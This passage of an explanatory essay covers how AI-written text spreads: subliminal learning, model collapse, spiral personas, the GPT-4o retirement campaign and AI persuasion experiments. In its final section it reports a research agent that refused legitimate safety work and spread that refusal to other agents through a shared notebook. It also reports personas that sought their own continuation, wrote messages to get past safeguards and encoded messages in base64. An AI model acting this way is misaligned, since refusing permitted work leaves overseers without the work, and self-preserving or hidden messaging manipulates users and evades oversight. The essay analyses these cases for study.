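Here "better" and "worse" are the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. If the answers are equally likely without the prompt, and the prompt makes the better one twice as likely as the other, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores, and a student trained on them can acquire the preference from that selection, even though nobody wrote any of the answers to express it.

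Subliminal learning is the best evidence that training text can pass on a disposition directly. A student model can pick up a fondness for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by a model that has it. The student can't be acting out a description, because the lists don't contain one. The disposition isn't necessarily a goal, though, and a fondness for owls falls well short of one. It also passes most reliably between closely related models. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between models with different starting weights. A variant called phantom transfer, which uses ordinary written answers instead of numbers, works better across models, but people and language models can often find traces of the preference in those answers.

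However, many published models are closely related, and developers often train one model on text from another. Even within a family such as Qwen, only models built on the same version share starting weights. To avoid subliminal learning, a developer could therefore generate training text with an unrelated model, but missing records of which models were built from which make it hard to know which are related.

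## What happens when models learn from text that earlier models wrote, again and again?

When a model learns from another model's writing, some of the text it then produces may end up in the training data of a third. This already happens through the web. Many developers train models on filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of the pages Common Crawl collected in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

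When models repeatedly learn from text that earlier models wrote, the text could lose variety by accident, or it could shift steadily in one direction. The difference matters because an accidental loss of variety does not carry a goal from one model to the next.

### Losing words by chance

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) works out how repeatedly training on earlier models' text affects n-gram models. These are simple programs that choose each word by looking up which words followed the previous few in their training text. A trigram model looks at the previous two, so if it was trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories, after "Sherlock Holmes" it picks among the words that followed that name, in proportion to how often each did.

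Suppose models write an entirely new corpus in each round, and nobody picks and chooses among their output. If a word makes up a fraction p of the old corpus, and the models draw M words independently, the chance that the word is missing from the new batch is

(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs once in a million words will be missing from a million-word sample about 37% of the time. It will appear exactly once another 37% of the time and more than once the remaining 26%, so on average its share doesn't change. But a basic n-gram model never produces a word that wasn't in its training text, so once the word has gone, it can't come back. Rare words disappear first because samples are more likely to miss them by chance, even though the process isn't biased against them.

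Biologists use the same mathematics, called the Wright–Fisher model, for genes that become common or rare through luck. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how, under pure sampling, a single form eventually takes over the whole corpus. Each form's chance of taking over equals its starting share. A plea for temperance that starts with 2% of the corpus has a 2% chance, the same as an equally common gardening tip.

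Riis ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle. After 12 rounds in which model output replaced all the text, 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but only 21% of the original three-word sequences did. If a pair of words doesn't appear together in a trigram model's training text, the model predicts the next word from the last word alone, so distinctive prose gradually gives way to generic prose. Carrying over half of each corpus unchanged preserved 84% of the vocabulary over the same number of rounds. This slows the loss but doesn't change the end result, because the text carried over doesn't restore words that have already disappeared.

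For *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), researchers trained 12 generations of trigram models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. A formula for pure drift, with nothing adjusted to fit the results, closely predicted the loss of words in every condition. New human text restored lost words, much as migrants bring new genes to an island.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues call it "model collapse" when models get worse by learning from their predecessors' output. They fine-tuned a small model from Meta on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on text written by the one before. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

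In most early studies of collapse, researchers discarded the old data after each round, but on the web, new text mostly joins the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the earlier data, but not when the stories accumulated alongside the originals.

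They explain the difference with a simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten units. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of what the next model learns from, and the total error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This comes to 1.55 units after ten rounds and never reaches 1.65, no matter how many rounds follow. The language-model experiments were less realistic than they sound, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "original" children's stories.

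Later results seem to conflict. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data in an accumulating corpus approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data prevents collapse, but a small fixed proportion may not be enough.

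Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser's team thought the same graph showed a model avoiding collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

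Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on developers deleting all their old data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the study of accumulating data, and so is not a neutral judge. But the point about deletion is a good one, because developers can keep using archives from before 2022, which contain very little AI text. Visokay's team ran a commercial detector on 20,100 pages from that period, and it flagged two as AI-written.

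### Publishing by a standard

People and software also decide which text to publish. Riis studies this by adding agents that look several words ahead before choosing the next word, and comparing two kinds of publishing rule.

Under a descriptive rule, the agents publish whatever they generate from the patterns already in the corpus. Once the corpus settles, it is shallow, meaning that a model with a short memory could have written it, and looking ahead no longer helps. A normative rule favours text that is good, correct or new. If its standard requires structure that a short-memory model can't produce, some of that structure survives.

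For example, a model that sees only the last two words can't plan a rhyme for the end of the next line. If an editor prints whatever such models write, rhyme will survive only by chance. But if the editor strongly prefers poems that rhyme, later models with longer memories will still have rhymes to learn from.

The theorem also limits how much structure can survive. The gap between the corpus and what a short-memory model would write from it, which Riis measures in bits, is at most

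L × log₂ s

where L is the number of extra words the agents look ahead and s is the number of different words in the language. In a toy language of five words, agents that look two words further ahead can maintain a gap of at most 4.64 bits.

Another of the theorems shows that a later model trained to predict the next word will reproduce the statistics of the published text as closely as its design allows, and that rejected drafts have no effect on it. Training on published text helps a model learn what a finished proof looks like, but may make it worse at searching for one, because nobody published the failed attempts.

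These proofs concern n-gram models. Current language models are transformers, neural networks that can generalise from similar contexts instead of looking up counts. Riis doesn't claim that they follow the same equations. The result about normative rules covers only rules that change gradually from acceptance to rejection.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a similar idea on transformers with 7 billion weights. They had a Llama 2 model write 50,000 passages, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. At each step, they scored how systematically the form of a sentence reflected its meaning.

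| What the next generation learned from | Score at the start | Score after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| All the passages | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| The 70% that another model rated highest | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Discarding text at random made no real difference, so the benefit came from the standard used to choose which text to keep. The rating model assessed whether passages worked well for tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries. It didn't score sentence structure directly, so the structure survived as a by-product of choosing useful text.

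Some of the changes in the unfiltered text were too consistent to be chance. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation, forms like "wringed" had replaced rare ones such as "wrung", while "went" lasted much longer. German verbs and Turkish word forms also became more regular. When Guo and colleagues began with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular, the score for sentence structure ended at 0.33, almost the same as the 0.31 for ordinary text. The models seem to have shifted both kinds of text towards the patterns they tend to produce. Part of this shift came from the experiment's design, because the researchers set the models to favour likely words. In Price's equation, this change counts as part of what happens during copying, so it is neither selection nor drift.

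### Rewriting without retraining

Models can pull text towards their habits even when nobody retrains them. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a text by a person, passed the result to another copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. They repeated this with 20 starting texts and several models. For properties such as toxicity, length and reading difficulty, they then fitted a line:

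final value = I + s × starting value

Here I and s are constants estimated from the chains. If s is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full, and if s is close to 0, every text ends up with much the same value of the measured property. Sperber's followers call this an attractor. The pull toward it was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger with open-ended instructions, such as to continue a text, than with instructions to rephrase it without changing its meaning.

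In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most likely next word, the chain usually fell into a short loop. Qwen alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama, given the same sentence, alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

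The chains kept producing new sentences for much longer when word choice included some randomness. Alternating between two models from different companies didn't stop sentences from recurring. A chain can lose variety without losing content, since one stuck between "begin" and "start" still keeps the information that there is a prologue.

### Signs on the web

Most of the text that models have learned from was written by people, so models have probably not yet gone through many rounds of learning from each other's writing on the web. Researchers can still use the web to study what happens when a lot of model-written text is added to human writing.

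In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. These sites scored 33% higher than other sites on similarity in meaning to one another, and about twice as high on positive tone. But the researchers found no significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate or its writing styles more uniform.

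*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella et al., 2026) examined millions of abstracts from a preprint website and found a similar mixture in scientific writing. From 2023 onwards, the most common words changed faster from year to year, but the total vocabulary grew more than earlier trends predicted. So far, these studies give more evidence that writing is changing in particular directions than that its vocabulary is shrinking.

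Estimates of how much text is AI-written depend heavily on the method. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay's team put the figure for English-only pages at 33% a month later. Both teams used the Open Pangram detector, but only Visokay's team corrected for the detector's mistakes. In tests, it missed about 28% of English text written entirely by AI. Correcting for that alone would raise the 10% to about 14%, so most of the gap must have other causes, perhaps including how much AI editing each team required before it counted a page.

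A Pew Research Center study by Bestvater's team found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure is less certain because the team could find publication dates for only 10% to 15% of pages.

### Filtering as selection

Developers can respond by mixing in human writing, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the standard remedy for collapse, or by removing AI text. To remove AI text, developers must first identify it, but *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse gave them no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus was contaminated.

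We can estimate how well a simple filter would work from the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured. Suppose a developer runs Open Pangram on 1,000 English-only pages, of which 328 contain AI text, and removes every page it flags. If Open Pangram catches AI-edited pages as often as fully AI-written ones, the filter removes about 238 of the 328, along with 30 pages that people wrote. About 12% of the remaining pages contain AI text.

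The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that combine English with another language, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages. A developer who used it to remove AI text would therefore also discard more than a quarter of the bilingual pages that people had written, and the next model would learn from less of that kind of writing.

Favouring well-connected websites would also reduce the amount of AI text in training data. About 12% of pages on the most central sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, contain AI text, compared with 28% on the least central. But the less central sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. If developers drop sites like these, they may lose the rare knowledge they hoped to protect from collapse.

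### When a corpus has a direction

Selection can change a corpus much faster than drift, at least for anything that isn't already rare. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a corpus of a million words, and models rewrite the whole corpus ten times. Chance alone would typically move the word's share by about 0.03 percentage points, up or down. If a filter made each use of the word 20% more likely to be kept than other words at every rewrite, the word's share would rise to about 5.9%.

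The final corpus alone might not show which process produced it, but running the loop again could. Drift would lose different rare words each time, while a filter or a habit the models share would push the text in much the same direction. Guo's unfiltered chains reached nearly the same score from two very different starting texts, so in that respect the loop fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with the models' own habits determining the target. Drift fits the definition poorly because nothing restores a particular balance of words after a disturbance.

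A corpus therefore pushes towards a particular outcome only where people or software favour that outcome when they rank, edit or filter text. This includes models that rewrite text in a consistent direction. Nobody has to intend the result. For example, the developer who chose the detector might not know that it was selecting against bilingual pages.

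## Can AI-written text change people, and use them to spread?

AI-written text often spreads only when a person copies it, for example by posting a chatbot's poem on a forum or pasting an old prompt into a new conversation. Text that encourages people to copy it is a replicator in Dawkins's sense. The best-known candidates appeared on Reddit in spring 2025, when users began to announce that their chatbots had woken up.

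### The spiral personas

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described these cases most fully. She set out to learn about "LLM-induced psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and avoided AI tools in case they sabotaged the work. Most of the people she found weren't psychotic, but each had a chatbot persona that encouraged them to do things on its behalf, including waking up more personas. Lopez calls these spiral personas, after their favourite symbol.

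In Lopez's account, a typical case began in April 2025, when someone with a new interest in ChatGPT reported that it had "awakened". The user had often started with a "seed", a prompt written to bring out an "awakened" persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half of them worked. In May, the user introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long statement in the persona's own voice. The user and the persona now called themselves a "dyad", often a romantic one, and the user stopped posting about anything else.

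In June, the pairs took up projects. Some wrote and tested new seeds. Others made "spores", longer files that describe a persona so that it can reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Some founded forums or campaigned for AI rights, and many published manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness, often with the stated aim of getting these ideas into future models' training data. By July, the personas were writing almost everything posted under their users' names. People dropped out at every stage, most often because the persona told a lie too blatant to ignore, and the trend declined from August.

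Some personas wrote in strings of emoji and alchemical symbols. Lopez asked several models to translate one of these messages, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Most of the translations were about minds that should not be confined, but they had little else in common, and one model found no meaning in the message. A model can pick up a mood from a message like this but can hardly get an instruction from it.

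Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model involved in most of them, in May 2024. Cases increased suddenly at the start of April 2025. She suspects that the main cause was an update to the model on 27 March, and that a feature introduced on 10 April, which let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, also contributed.

### Evidence from public posts

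Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. By her figures, ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users at the time, so even 50,000 cases would be about one user in 3,800.

Lopez was looking for accounts that fitted a pattern, so the ones she collected naturally resemble each other. People who tried a seed and got bored would have left little trace, as would people who talked to a spiral persona every night but never posted about it. Lopez lists traits that seemed to predict who became involved, such as heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. But she had no comparison group, so these traits may make people more vulnerable to spiral personas, or they may just be common among people who post on forums about awakened AI.

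The start date is also uncertain. According to *AI Craziness Notes*, the researcher Jan Kulveit saw signs of the same thing before 2025. The discussion under Lopez's essay lists Sydney, the Bing chatbot's character, among the likely ancestors.

Private conversations show parts of the process that forum posts leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model label them and checked a sample themselves. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In 21%, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. These claims were much more common in longer conversations, but the logs can't show whether the claims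 kept people talking or long conversations led to the claims.

One of the 19 asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into a series of conversations, revising it along the way. Lopez would probably call this a spore. But this study had no comparison group either. The participants had come forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. Ordinary chats with the same models might contain nearly as much flattery.

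### The pattern and the persona

Lopez calls a spiral persona a parasite only when it harms its user. She thinks most spiral personas do this by reinforcing false beliefs. She also thinks the persona, rather than the language model behind it, is the agent. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) takes the comparison with parasites more literally and reaches a different conclusion about what the parasite is.

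Douglas argues that the parasite in spiral persona cases is the pattern of information that can pass between models and people, because the pattern is what multiplies. The person under the persona's influence isn't the parasite, and Douglas considers the persona itself more like a symptom. He compares the pattern to a virus, which can't move or act by itself, or to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

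Suppose one persona tells its user that it doesn't mind when a chat ends, and another says it dreads the end of every chat. The second persona's user is more likely to save it in a file and ask others to help keep it going. After many rounds of this, most personas in circulation will express dread, even if none of them tried to manipulate anyone. Douglas concludes that a persona can be sincere and kind and still be part of a pattern that harms people. A persona's good intentions therefore don't make the pattern harmless. He adds that selection might favour personas that appear to suffer, or even personas that do suffer, which makes their pleas harder to interpret.

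A parasite that needs its host alive for a long time tends to be milder than one that can spread after the host has collapsed. Douglas expects something similar of AI-written text that spreads through people. A persona in a private relationship that lasts for months depends on a user who can keep functioning. A manifesto aimed at training data needs someone to upload it only once, so the pattern can survive even if the user can no longer function afterward. If AI systems pass the pattern directly to one another, nothing selects against harming people.

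Seeds and spores clearly vary, and people do copy them. Selection also requires that their content affect how often people copy them, which is less certain. Douglas made predictions that would help settle this, and GPT-4o's retirement provided an unplanned test of some of them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, and did not bring it back.

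Lopez says that GPT-4o itself inspired the first campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's similar warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. In August, GPT-4o returned after a disturbance because its effect on people made them campaign for it.

The campaigners gave more ordinary reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping the model. The most common reasons, with up to two counted per post, were trust or a relationship (37%), the way the model wrote (31%), users' rights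 (29%) and the lack of an equivalent (28%).

Both samples reflect a committed minority. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts per account, and Lai's came from only 381. Neither sample shows how many campaigners had a spiral persona. Someone who had spent a year learning to write novels with GPT-4o had good reason to complain without being under anyone's influence.

Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before its February retirement, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They could imitate its style but couldn't copy its weights, which OpenAI had never published. Wu notes that OpenAI also withdrew the version for developers that matched the later ChatGPT model. The most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024, before the spiral trend began.

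People in the campaign helped carry part of the old model's manner into its successors by asking for it. OpenAI says that the complaints "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, and that users can now adjust how warm ChatGPT sounds.

### Checking the predictions

Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to Reddit or to training data. He wrote that a trend still as uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. There is little sign of separate strains. The dyads Lopez described often used several routes at once, writing seeds, keeping a spore and publishing a manifesto, and Douglas counts such mixing against the parasite view. But he also said that a small population would go through too few generations for strains to develop, so their absence is weaker evidence than it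 would be if spiral personas had become common.

The population seems to have shrunk. One reader of Douglas's essay observed that new cases had largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone. The decline had begun in August 2025, when only paying customers could get GPT-4o back and everyone else had GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit that opened chats with both models on topics such as conspiracy theories, manic ideas and spiral themes. In one chat, GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". GPT-5 more often calmed the conversation. Newer models aren't reliably safe, though. The auditors found that the behaviour of one version of GPT-5 had completely reversed between August and October, and a support group has heard from people whose delusions developed with more recent models.

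Another prediction was that behaviours that help a pattern survive would persist while its symbols changed. Asking for continuity, campaigning for AI rights and spreading seeds should all help, whereas spirals and alchemical signs seem easy to replace. The behaviours have kept appearing. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that about 31% of posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, concerned the agents' own sentience, autonomy and identity. But the experiments on mind viruses showed that language models favour these themes even before any selection, so their persistence is weak evidence of selection. At least one symbol has lasted too. A reader of Lopez's essay found a Moltbook post that called for private channels between agents and ended with the alchemical sign for fire, which spiral personas had used constantly.

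Douglas also predicted that if companies tried to suppress the personas, variants that got past the countermeasures would spread within months, mostly through selection rather than planning. Lopez had already seen two personas switch to base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, so the users passing on their messages probably couldn't read them. Companies have since added countermeasures, such as ChatGPT's ability to move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2025. The best-documented response to losing GPT-4o was people deliberately trying to rebuild it, which doesn't support the prediction because it involved planning.

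The predictions have done poorly so far, and the success of the best one has a simpler explanation. Douglas had listed some reasons they might fail. Companies replace models every few months, which may wipe out a pattern before it can adapt, and people can combine parts of different seeds as they like, so strains may never become distinct.

### Altruism and flattery

A reader of Lopez's essay proposed that users were acting from misguided altruism. Someone who believes that a text comes from a suffering mind that needs help would naturally post it on Reddit. The reader compared the parasite view to describing how the Bible gets people to build churches and recruit others without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

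Lopez replied that people's motives don't determine whether something is a parasite, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also thought that many users had less noble motives, because the personas had told them they were special. Another reader defended the parasite view by arguing that texts containing claims of sentience will spread whether or not the claims are true. The first reader answered that this explanation already relies on psychology, since it works only if people care about sentient beings.

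This dispute resembles the one about the witch trials, and a similar compromise seems right. Altruism explains why a particular user posts a particular manifesto, while selection might explain why manifestos that plead for help outnumber those that don't. Testing this would mean comparing how often people copied seeds with and without such pleas, as Adamic and colleagues did for Facebook posts. Nobody seems to have done this for spiral personas.

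The more damaging objection is that spiral personas are a by-product of training models to please people. A reader of Douglas's essay pointed out that training text contains plenty of vaguely spiritual writing, which some people find extremely engaging. If developers reward a model for answers that users like, the model may learn to produce this kind of text whenever a conversation leans that way, even if no idea in the text is good at spreading itself. The reader compared the result to a guru who discovers a talent for mystical talk and keeps using it because people respond well.

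This explains several facts that the parasite view does not. Cases multiplied within days of an update to one model and dwindled after the company replaced it. People who had apparently never met also came up with the same ideas. Lopez reports that some users were upset to find their "own" insights on other people's pages, and she takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently. They probably did, because everyone was talking to the same model.

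But training doesn't explain everything. One of Lopez's readers, who described spending several months in a trance-like state with ChatGPT, said pasting in a short description brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character. So a pattern can move to a model whose training would rarely have produced it unprompted. On present evidence, GPT-4o's training started most of the cases, users' beliefs led them to post the results, and copied text helped some personas survive a change of model. Selection among the texts may also have contributed, but nobody has measured it.

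### One persuasive conversation

Experiments give a better idea of how much AI-written text can change people's minds, because researchers randomly assign who reads what. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

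| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 14 points |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. Without limits, they made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Across types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

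In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p. This matters for the spread of text because it shows that a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they think. But donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than spending every evening promoting a persona.

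Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy discussions. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

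### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People in these studies had agreed to discuss a political topic with someone trying to convince them, whereas most chatbot users are asking about everyday things such as a recipe or a spreadsheet. To study persuasion in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

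After some participants had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against each participant's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

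| | Quiet argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the full opinion scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of uncertainty on that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The quiet approach failed partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention of it. Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect among people who did receive the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose earlier chats had offered more openings were no more persuaded. In a typical conversation where the subject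 arose, the chatbot wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing also exaggerates the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but many participants in the quiet group were measured days or weeks after they last read about basic income. Those who had a suitable opening in the final 24 hours shifted by about 0.10 standard deviations, roughly three times the average for the whole group. If the 21 points faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg's study did, about 3 would be left after ten months.

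Even this restrained campaign made participants in the quiet group slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

### Borrowed words

People can also pick up a chatbot's habits without being persuaded of anything. It is hard to tell from written text whether a person has adopted a word or just pasted it, so researchers have studied speech. Yakura and colleagues analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", abruptly became more common after its release.

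Some speakers may have been reading from scripts ChatGPT helped write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reduced this problem by using 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while synonyms that AI doesn't favour showed no consistent change. Technology podcasters probably use chatbots more than most people, and some of these words may have been coming into fashion anyway. Still, the two studies together make it likely that AI has had some influence on how people talk.

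The word "delve" spread as a side effect of how OpenAI trained its model, and presumably nobody at the company intended it. People who have never used ChatGPT can now pick the word up from other speakers, for example on a podcast.

### Does slow influence add up?

An average shift of one percentage point could matter if a chatbot is popular. If a model with 100 million users made each of them one percentage point more likely to support a policy, it would add about a million supporters. Velez's experiment was not designed to produce such a total, because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view and so pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A model with an unintended leaning would push everyone in the same direction. But it might raise the subject even less often than Velez's chatbot, because nobody would have told it to look for chances to bring it up. The true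 effect in the experiment could also have been zero.

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. If the effect in Hackenburg's study shrank by the same proportion every month, it would have to lose about 17% a month to fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months. Suppose a chatbot's leaning moves its users by 0.1 points each month. If nothing faded, they would shift by 12 points in ten years. If the effect faded by 17% a month, the total shift would level off at about 0.6 points, where users would lose as much each month as the chatbot added.

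This is only a rough guide, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect at just two times, and whatever remains of it after ten months may last much longer. But it fits the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, which showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

The calculation also assumes that only the chatbot renews the influence, but other people can renew it too. Once a word enters common speech, every use reinforces it, and a user with a spiral persona could visit forums where everyone else had one. An influence that gives people something to repeat to each other could therefore outlast the model that started it, while a slight leaning on an obscure policy will probably fade because it has no such support.

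Averages can also hide severe effects on a few people. Participants in Velez's study saw basic income mentioned a handful of times in two months. People in Moore's study exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot about subjects they cared about deeply, and one of them died by suicide. Their conversations were much more like the open persuasion that moved opinion by 21 points, but they lasted far longer and the users chose to keep coming back.

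## Should threat models include optimizers that are not agents?

In 2026 Anthropic had a series of AI agents look for new ways to bring out bad behaviour in models, as part of safety research. One agent noted in its reasoning that the task seemed to be tuning datasets to get past safety monitoring. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), it accepted that the research was legitimate but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook, and later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slow, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

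Nobody had attacked the company, and the agent that wrote the note had apparently acted out of moral concern. Shutting that agent down after three days would have achieved little, because the other agents were already following the note. A threat model that lists only attackers and misaligned AI systems has no obvious place for the note. It needs one only if listing such things would change what people do about them.

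### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. An example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, but that person may change along the way. Under Flint's definition, the group is an optimizing system with the restaurant as its target. Critch points out that the easiest way to keep one person from going to the restaurant may be to talk the whole group out of it.

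In the essay's main story, companies buy software to automate management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they are doing any harm. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate too, whereas in the main story the companies stop using banks. The ending is the same each time because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain outcomes like this better than the choices of particular firms do.

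Critch wrote all three versions to end the same way, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. One objection is that if every company's AI manager faithfully served its shareholders, and the shareholders wanted to live, somebody ought to stop. Critch replied in the discussion afterward that the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Each board would like to review its AI manager's decisions, but reviews slow the company down, so it gives them up while wishing the other boards would keep theirs. This is plausible for some decisions, but it is harder to believe that the boards would keep failing to agree until the drinking water ran out, since by then they would all have an overwhelming reason to negotiate.

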